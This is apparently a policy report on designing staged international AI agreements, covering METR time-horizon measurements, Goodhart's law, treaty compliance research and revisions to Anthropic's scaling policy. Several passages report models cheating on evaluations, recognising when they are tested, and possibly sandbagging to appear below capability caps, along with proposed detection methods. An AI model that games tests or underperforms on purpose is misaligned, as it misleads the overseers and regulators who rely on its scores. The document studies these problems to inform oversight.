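METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the interval for the lowest estimate extends well above the cap, and the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends below it. If the agreement named no scoring rule, OpenAI could defend 11.3 hours and a rival government could defend 270 hours using the same tests.

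METR still judged, from other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Evaluators can use any evidence they have when a threshold is written in words, but a cap that refers only to the time horizon would force them to choose one of three figures they do not trust.

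The agreement must also specify the success rate at which it measures a model's time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for a model exactly at a 16-hour cap measured at 50%, its horizon at 80% would be about an hour and a half.

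The right success rate to measure depends on the harm. An employer who wants dependable work cares about rates of 80% or more, but an attacker who can try repeatedly, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may need much less. With a 50% chance each time, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, and even a 20% chance each time gives 67%. For such harms, a cap based on 50% success may be too lenient.

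### Tests without enough hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A few months earlier, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end of the interval was about 13 times the lower end for Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

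When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score shows only its minimum capability, so nobody can tell whether it is slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires. The longest tasks take about a day, so a 16-hour cap is near the top of the test's range, where the test is weakest and the agreement would rely on it most.

Evaluators can add harder tasks, as METR did in November 2026 when it extended its set with much longer and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), relying on another outlet's account, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If that is right, the best models have already passed a 16-hour cap by a wide margin. In METR's own account of the new tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities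 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Longer tasks are expensive to build, because someone has to establish how long they take a person. Adding them to a test can also change the results for models that evaluators have already tested, so a treaty that cites a number of hours has to specify the version of the test or provide a way to convert old results into new ones.

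Another option is a test without a pass mark. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. It tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, giving six models up to $10,000 for each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported horizon estimates from $0 to $3,300. The test has no obvious ceiling, since a model can always make the training a little faster. But small gains are hard to tell from chance, and the apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

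Adding longer tasks does not make the test resemble ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued that the horizon is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace workers, partly because a computer scores every task, no other agents take part and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reported that internal OpenAI and Google data show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. METR's new tests support this view. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

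If these critics are right, a cap of 16 hours on METR's tasks would block models that could manage only much shorter tasks in real research. The cap could be needlessly strict if the danger lies in automated research, where judgement matters. The gap between METR's tasks and real work would matter less for finding software flaws, where a computer can often check the answer.

### Test conditions, and models that recognise a test

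The same model can get different scores depending on how people test it. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions influence how often a model cheats, and in GPT-5.6 Sol's case cheating changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Outside testers often have little time, so their results may show only the minimum a model can do. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists this as a limitation of the tests by METR and Epoch AI.

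Most companies today have a commercial reason to get high scores. A cap would give developers close to the limit a reason to get low ones, which they could do by using weak prompts, a small computing budget or a version of the model whose safeguards make it refuse some tasks. Evaluators would have to set these conditions in advance. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol both as released and in a "railfree" version.

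Models have also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggest that the model could often tell a test from real use even when it did not mention this in its reasoning. Counting only the cases in which a model writes that it may be under test therefore underestimates how often models recognise tests. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

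A model that recognises a test won't necessarily perform badly on it on purpose, but one that could do both might appear to be below a threshold that it had passed. OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and tests for this behaviour, known as sandbagging. A company could also train a model to underperform, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a likely way to evade rules based on capability scores. The group suggests training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and having automated auditors look for signs that the company trained it to hold back. It thinks this would probably work but presents no trial of the method.

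METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught and reported the behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### How far below the limit to stay

If a measurement is uncertain, the parties can set a working limit below the real one. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scale between a model and a threshold. In 2024 the company admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict with its methods whether a model was that far from a threshold. It replaced the figure with a general duty to estimate how further development would affect a model.

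To account for random error, the parties could require the upper end of the interval, not just the central estimate, to fall below the cap. In METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, the upper end was about 3.5 times the estimate. At that ratio, a model would need an estimate below 4.5 hours to satisfy a 16-hour cap. This working limit would be 2.9 hours at the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.4 hours at the ratio for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because a narrower interval would raise the working limit, developers would have a reason to pay for better tests.

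The limit also needs a further allowance for progress between tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months and evaluators test a company's models every six months, the horizon of its best model could grow about threefold between tests. Combined with the margin for GPT-5.6 Sol, this allowance would lower the working limit from 4.5 hours to less than an hour and a half. Governments would be unlikely to accept such a limit, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, already had a horizon of about three hours. They could avoid this second allowance by requiring a test of every new model before anyone inside or outside the company uses it.

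The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is larger than any reasonable margin. The parties need to agree on the scoring rule beforehand, and the evaluators should repair the faulty tasks and rerun them before giving a verdict. The agreement should also specify whether to use 50% or 80% success, and set a lower rate for harms that an attacker can attempt many times.

When a model reaches a test's ceiling, the test can't provide an upper estimate from which to subtract a margin. The test therefore needs many tasks well above the cap, and the agreement could count a model that solves most of them as over the limit until someone builds a harder test. The margin for weak prompting should be based on how much scores have risen when a second team with more time tested the same models.

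Lowering the working limit does not protect against deliberate underperformance, because a model, or the company that trained it, could lower the score by any amount. If the limit were cut from 16 hours to 4, a model could aim for 3. Evaluators would need evidence besides the score, such as training records and results after further training on the tested tasks.

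## How can a party meet an interim target and be unable to meet the final one?

Safety margins and better tests can show that a party is below a limit today, but not whether it could meet a stricter limit in three years, as the invented case of Southland showed. A party can end up in Southland's position without acting in bad faith, because a target gives it reasons to work on some things and neglect others.

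### Targets that stand in for something else

Suppose an agreement's final standard is that AI models must not help anyone make a weapon. The interim target is that a model must refuse at least 950 requests from a fixed list of 1,000 dangerous ones. A developer trains its model on similar requests until it refuses 990. This meets the interim target, but someone who words a request unusually, or splits it into harmless-looking questions, may still get as much help as before.

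Goodhart's law describes this problem. Writing about monetary economics in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

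Often the measure and the goal were only loosely correlated from the start. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which produces a tall team but probably not the best one. A correlation can also hold over the usual range and fail outside it. Among models trained in ordinary ways, those that refuse more of the list may well be safer, but a model trained specifically to refuse the whole list is unlike any of them. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. This classification of failures comes from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two forms: raising the measure may not advance the goal because one does not cause the other, or someone may game the measure on purpose.

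El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage this does depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose a developer chooses the best of 1,000 safety methods by test score. The winner will be a good method if every score is within a few points of the truth. But if a handful of scores are far too high, the winner will probably be one of those, and the choice will be useless. In what they call the strong form of the law, pushing the score higher makes the true result worse. That could happen here if the extra training taught a model to recognise the test and behave worse everywhere else.

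A proxy for safety that works in the first stage can also fail in the final one, when the parties rely on it most. A developer can often meet a lenient first target without doing anything special for the test, so its score is still some evidence of safety. As the targets tighten, the developer has more reason to raise the score itself, whether or not that improves safety.

### Cheap cuts first

In a hypothetical case, a party carries out 100 units of a restricted activity and agrees to cut this to 70 units by year three and 20 by year eight. It can make the first 30 units of cuts for $1 million each by dropping work it hardly needs. The next 50 units of cuts require a method that does not exist, such as a safer process that gives the same benefit.

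In year three the party meets its interim target of 70 units, having spent $30 million. It has cut ten units a year, the same pace it needs to reach 20 by year eight, so anyone who extends the line on the chart will expect it to get there on time. But the cheap cuts have run out, and the party has not started developing the method. If that takes six years, it had to start by year two to finish by year eight, a year before the first target was due. The target of 70 gave it no reason to start, since research would not have lowered its count.

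The party could still reach 20 by stopping most of the activity, so "unable" means unable at a price it would accept. If each of the 50 units is worth $10 million a year to the party, stopping them costs $500 million a year, compared with $30 million in total for the first stage. At that price, the party will probably ask for more time, leave the agreement or cheat.

The same thing can happen when the method exists but is slow to introduce. In *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2013) modelled an economy that emits 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and has two ways to cut its emissions.

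| Measure | Cost per tonne | Largest possible cut (tonnes a year) | Fastest yearly increase in the cut (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheap" | $30 | 1.5 billion | 60 million |
| "Deep" | $60 | 3.5 billion | 50 million |

The economy must cut 0.75 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2020 and 3.75 billion by 2050. A planner who considers only the 2020 target relies partly on the cheap measure and spends $28 billion by then. One who also considers 2050 uses only the deep measure, starting in 2006, and spends $112 billion. Both plans produce the same emissions in 2020, so an inspector who checked only that total could not tell them apart.

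Under the cheaper plan, however, the 2050 target becomes impossible to meet. If the deep measure starts only in 2021, it can cut 30 × 50 million = 1.5 billion tonnes by 2050. The cheap measure adds its maximum of 1.5 billion, for a total of 3 billion, which is 0.75 billion too little. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte chose these figures for illustration. The result depends on the deep measure being slow and on the planner being unable to pay to speed it up. If the planner could, the late start would make the final target more expensive but not necessarily impossible.

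### Documents and procedures

Some interim targets require a document. An agreement might give every developer two years to file a plan for keeping more capable models under control. A developer could write the plan in a month, and an inspector could confirm that it was filed, without either of them knowing whether it would work. Negotiators have good reasons to like such targets, which are quick to check and reveal few secrets.

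Governments can comply in the same way. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that a state may count as compliant once it has passed the required laws and regulations, although an effective regulator also needs expertise, money and sound technical judgement. Even in the United States and West Germany, which had export controls, some companies supplied Iraq's nuclear weapons programme.

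Requiring the developer to carry out its plan would help, but might not be enough. Suppose a committee meets every week and checks each new model against a list of 40 items. The minutes are complete and the staff take the work seriously, but nobody has evidence that the 40 items make loss of control less likely. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this *means–ends decoupling*, where people carry out a practice that has little connection with its purpose. They contrast it with the more familiar gap between policy and practice, where an organisation adopts a rule and ignores it. An auditor who visits the committee would discover that a rule was being ignored, but could easily miss that it was useless.

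Bromley and Powell expect that when people cannot easily see whether the means serve the end, organisations will build more complicated internal structures, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their main goals. In the example, the developer might move researchers from work on control methods to the team that fills in the checklist. Meeting the interim target would then make the final standard harder to meet. Bromley and Powell based their argument on a review of research on organisations, and how far it applies to AI developers is an open question. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that research on corporate responsibility should study what companies' activities do for society and the environment, and not only whether companies carry them out.

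### Work that moves elsewhere, or happens early

A limit on one quantity gives a party a reason to do more of what the limit doesn't cover. Under a cap on training compute, developers can spend more on inference or distillation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) recall in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that the American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze launchers for land-based missiles but let both sides add missiles on submarines. In the invented case above, the party could move 30 units of its activity to an uncounted category and report 70 units while its true total stayed at 100. If the final standard covers both categories, the party still has to cut 80 units, with three fewer years to do it.

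Parties can also do the work before a limit starts. Suppose a developer normally does four large training runs a year, and a new limit will allow only one. It does seven in the year before the limit and one in the year after. Its report shows a fall from seven to one, but it has done eight runs over the two years, as many as usual. For a while it can use the models it has stockpiled, so it puts off learning how to manage with fewer runs. By the time those models are out of date, the next, stricter limit may have taken effect.

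Percentage targets give parties another reason to increase activity before the baseline is set. A party that expects to cut 30% from next year's level can first raise its activity from 100 to 130 units. Cutting 30% then brings it down to 91 units, which meets the target but is only nine units below where it started.

### A final standard that nobody has written

Negotiators often know they disagree about the last stage. According to Chayes and Chayes, they tend to cover such disagreements with wording that each party can interpret as it likes. They can also promise to settle the terms later, as a 1980 protocol on land-based pollution of the Mediterranean did with the "standards and timetables" for eliminating that pollution.

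Even when it is sensible to delay defining a standard, the parties have to prepare to meet it in the meantime. Northland might take "reliable human control", the undefined condition in its pact with Southland, to mean that a person can shut the model down within a minute, and spend three years building shutdown systems. Southland might take it to mean that a person approves every important action, and build approval systems. In the third year, each government would want the definition that its own developers already meet. They might have agreed more easily at the start, when neither knew which definition would suit it.

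### How much a pass should reassure anyone

A government that sees its rival meet an interim target will want to know whether the rival can also meet the final standard. It can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability if it can estimate how often capable and incapable parties would meet the interim target. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the chance that a party can meet the final standard is 50% before the milestone. Capable parties pass the milestone 95% of the time, and incapable ones pass 80% of the time because it is easy. After a pass, the chance that the party is capable is:

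(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 54%

Out of 100 capable and 100 incapable parties, 95 of the first group and 80 of the second would pass, so a pass hardly separates them. With a harder milestone that incapable parties pass only 20% of the time, the result is:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.475 ÷ 0.575 ≈ 83%

A failure is informative in both cases.

| Share of incapable parties that pass | Chance of capability after a pass | Chance of capability after a failure |
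|---|---|---|
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

An easy milestone can therefore expose a party in serious trouble, but only one party in eight would fail it. Passing about nine easy milestones would give as much reassurance as passing the harder one, but only if the results were independent. If the same easy measures are enough for all nine, the later passes add almost no reassurance.

Nobody will know the true pass rates in advance, but the parties can ask how a party unable to meet the final target would meet the interim one. In the 100-unit example, it would make the 30 cheap cuts, as a capable party would. Both would nearly always pass, so in year three the government should be about as unsure as it was at the start whether the party can meet the final target.

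### The dispute over what high compliance proves

Scholars of international relations have argued over a similar inference for whole treaties. Chayes and Chayes start by assuming that states tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can test this statistically, but they find it plausible for several reasons. Officials follow rules by routine because weighing costs and benefits each time takes effort. States also negotiate treaties to fit their interests before signing, and they feel some obligation to keep their word.

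Chayes and Chayes think that when states fail to comply, deliberate cheating is seldom the reason. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes time. For instance, four years after countries signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the controlled chemicals, as it required. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Downs and colleagues call this the "managerial" view, because it treats failures as problems for the parties to manage through help, openness and better ways of settling disputes.

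Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties but dispute what this proves. In their analogy, a school board member finds that orchestras that rehearse little make no more mistakes than orchestras that rehearse often, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras that rehearse little chose easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements they expect to violate.

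To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If the party with 100 units would have dropped to 75 anyway, a target of 70 has a depth of only five units, even though the total cut is 30.

Some researchers argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to equal reductions. As the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to support a reduction of 5%, but even a threat to end it forever cannot support a reduction of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point helps to explain why keeping an easy first promise is weak evidence that a party will keep a harder one.

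This argument has weaknesses, several of which Downs and colleagues admit. Measuring depth requires a guess about what would have happened without the treaty, and they call their estimates crude. Their argument fails if few important agreements tempt the parties to cheat, and they had no direct way to determine how many do. The large arms cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War also look like deep cooperation without enforcement. They reply that the Soviet collapse had changed what the parties would have done without a treaty, which is reasonable but hard to test.

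Neither side treats compliance as proof that a treaty works. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. The disagreement matters more when deciding how to respond to a party that is heading for failure. If the party is unwilling, penalties may change its mind, and if it lacks a capacity that other parties have, they can help. In the 100-unit case, either penalties or help could have got research started in year one. By year eight neither would be much use, because no penalty or grant can immediately produce a method that nobody has.

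### The best case for easy first steps

A demanding first target would avoid some of these problems, but it might also prevent an agreement. Chayes and Chayes describe the common solution of starting with low demands and raising them as the parties gain experience. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. A 1985 convention required little more than cooperation and research, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to halve their use of certain chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to end that use by the same date. Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol itself caused much of the reduction.

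An easy stage gives governments time to hire inspectors, settle what a report should contain and find out which members can't produce one. Chayes and Chayes also think governments can discover their interests while negotiating, so a state that would refuse a strict limit today might accept it after taking part for some years. Wide membership can matter more than strictness. If 20 equal parties each cut 10 units, the total is 200, but if only four take part and each cuts 40, the total is 160.

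How much these benefits help with the final standard depends on what people do in the early stage. Inspectors who learn to count chips in the first stage will be useful in the last if it also limits chips, but much less useful if it concerns how models behave. Likewise, making 30 cuts at $1 million each doesn't show what the next 50 will cost. Easy steps make most sense when they use the skills and equipment that the final stage needs, and when the slow work of developing missing methods starts at the same time. The easy stage must also end early enough to leave time for that work. The parties need a scheduled occasion to tighten the target, because otherwise the states that prefer the easy one can keep it by doing nothing.

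Downs and colleagues suggest starting instead with a small group of states that are unlikely to break the rules often and can therefore set and enforce a stricter standard. They say they do not know whether states have to choose between a strict agreement and a broad one. For AI, much would depend on who stayed outside, because a strict limit among four countries would do little good if a developer in a fifth could build the dangerous system alone.

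## What happened when an AI threshold or deadline arrived before its safeguards were ready?

Four sets of AI rules have reached a date or capability level set in advance: a pledge that companies made at a summit in Seoul, Anthropic's safety policy, OpenAI's safety policy, and the EU's AI Act. Some safeguards were ready in time. When they were not, the company or government that wrote the rule usually changed it.

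### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below them. If no safeguards could do so, the company would not develop or release the model. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

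By the time the summit took place in Paris in February 2025, 20 organisations had signed, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The British government added the later signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February, days before the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* states that companies with an existing framework did not need to write another.

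In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. The six signatories missing from the count were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. By METR's count, at most ten of the 16 met the deadline, or nine excluding xAI, whose document was still a draft at the time of the summit.

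METR also recorded what the frameworks contained. The last column below applies its findings to the original signatories.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) | Original signatories whose framework contains it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | 10 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 9 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 8 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 6 |
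| Plans to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 7 |

Half of the original signatories therefore had a framework with capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia described safeguards but set no capability level that would trigger them. That did not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds by estimated risk or by the setting in which people use a model. The lack of conditions for halting development is harder to excuse, because Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had all agreed in Seoul to stop in the extreme case. METR found no such conditions in their frameworks, and in Cohere's it found none for stopping release either.

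METR's table shows whether a framework contains an element such as a threshold, but a threshold can be present even if nobody can measure it. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, set its biological threshold at the point where a model's abilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which is broad enough that a search engine could arguably meet it. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed one of its thresholds, but left for later the question of which safeguards would fit the danger. Only xAI and Magic, a small developer of coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks.

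Microsoft avoided numerical thresholds, explaining in its framework that qualitative ones were more flexible while methods of assessing risk were still new. The Seoul commitments had allowed for this by stating that the companies' approaches might change with the science. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compared nine sets of rules for advanced AI, ranked the commitments among the two least demanding. The paper describes their wording as probably the result of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

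A company that arrived at the Paris meeting without a framework risked little. The commitments were voluntary, set no penalty and named no one to enforce the deadline or review the frameworks. CSIS also describes how governments lost interest in safety during those months. The organisers called the meeting the AI Action Summit, and international meetings turned towards investment and adoption.

The pledge still had some effect. Several companies published their first framework shortly before the summit, and California, New York and the EU have since made a published framework part of their rules for the largest developers.

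### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Existing models needed ASL-2. Anthropic described ASL-3 in advance and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it" because some rules would take effect before anyone could write the later ones.

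This promise was close to a readiness milestone, because the company was not supposed to enter one stage until it had described the next. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic also pledged to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever development outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

Anthropic began to loosen its policy in October 2024. It had reviewed the policy's first year and disclosed, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. The new version extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also changed what happened when a model reached the threshold for copying itself and surviving without human help. Reaching that threshold had required ASL-3 safeguards, but now led only to further testing,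 because Anthropic had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to need ASL-3.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 31 March 2025, dropped the promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider all the thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. That is a fair objection to numbered levels, since a model might be excellent at biology and poor at research. But the new commitment was weaker, because a company can reconsider its thresholds without defining anything. Version 2.1 did add a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the automated research threshold in two.

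Less than two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which would have been the deadline for the original promise. The company had described some of the capabilities that would require more than ASL-3, but the ASL-4 safeguards remained largely undefined.

### The safeguards that were ready

Anthropic's ASL-3 is the clearest case in which the safeguards were ready when the threshold arrived. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for four layers of protection against misuse: controlling who had access, running classifiers (models that screen requests and answers) during use, monitoring conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and responding quickly to any new way of getting round the safeguards. It activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed it.

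Anthropic later judged that the standard was feasible at a reasonable cost, and that the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the order of events. The policy set requirements for the next safeguards more than a year before they were needed, so engineers knew what to build.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating the standard that month, Anthropic amended its security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working under pressure from a state. The earlier wording had excluded only the most sophisticated of the state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards could cause this more easily than a theft could.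 The argument is plausible, but the amendment's timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic would have met the standard as it stood in April.

### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. Version 2.2 defined AI R&D-4 as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached that level, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case describing the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models this capable.

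Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic replaced it with a single, higher threshold for automated research and no longer committed to the affirmative case. They also note that Anthropic moved tougher protection against theft by states from its own obligations to its recommendations for the industry.

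The largest change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was to the pause pledge. Version 2.2 had opened with a public commitment not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped that language. According to Firstpost, Anthropic confirmed in a statement to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by the pledge, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

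In its longer explanation, Anthropic first argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company also admitted that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the level of risk unclear. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but those results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

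The research organisation RAND describes SL5 as a level of security that would stop the most capable state attackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic had expected to need government help by this stage and had not received it. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It chose to drop the obligation openly, which at least keeps the stricter standard as a written goal. The governments in the Northland example faced the same choice when their cap ran out.

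Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In one, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Neither commitment applies if a rival with poor safeguards is close behind, which is the situation the company fears most. A third commitment, to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, does not necessarily require a delay.

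Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must state whether it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other developers' models add just as much risk.

### The argument over the change

Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now doubted safety commitments from any AI company. In a second post, thezvi called the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time and nothing in it seems likely to bind the company. That post also quotes the view that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone else, its experiment in governing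 itself has largely failed.

Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On this reading, the pledge had been conditional for well over a year before version 3.0. That weakens the charge that Anthropic abandoned an absolute promise. But the pledge was in the policy's first sentence and the exception was only in a footnote, and the company did little to correct readers who thought the pledge was absolute.

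The two authors initially disliked the update but came to support it on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A company that expects to escape a pledge, they argue, is tempted to claim that its models add little risk. Thresholds that trigger burdensome requirements have a similar effect, because the company that does the testing has a reason not to announce that it has reached one. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do.

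They still list several drawbacks. A pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious, and a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk while defending a release will not attract the same attention. Other companies copied Anthropic's first policy and may now copy its retreat without adopting the reports. The new measures also rely largely on Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress. They also argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has been.

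Competition is the excuse that matters most for the design of a staged agreement. A single company could honestly claim that stopping alone would achieve little. That claim would be much weaker under an agreement that also bound its rivals, but the tests would still be ambiguous and the security would still be missing.

Four more versions followed between April and July 2026, and none restored the pledge. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside review of a Risk Report. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 revised the thresholds for new weapons and for automated research. Version 3.4 also guaranteed that at least 200 staff would see a fully unredacted report, down from everyone with regular clearance.

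### Anthropic reaches the research threshold

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had now met the threshold, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

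Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold almost four months before the company announced it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Some of the planned safeguards were ready. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's plans for this threshold included ambitious security projects, full records of its AI development, tests of its models' goals, and an internal team better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do the same. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met the goal for the internal team on 6 October, almost three months early. It built an automated system and compared the results with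 those of the company's reward programmes for outsiders from April to September. The security projects had started by April, but the plan was to complete them.

The outside review in the plan had also taken place, but the public cannot easily check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

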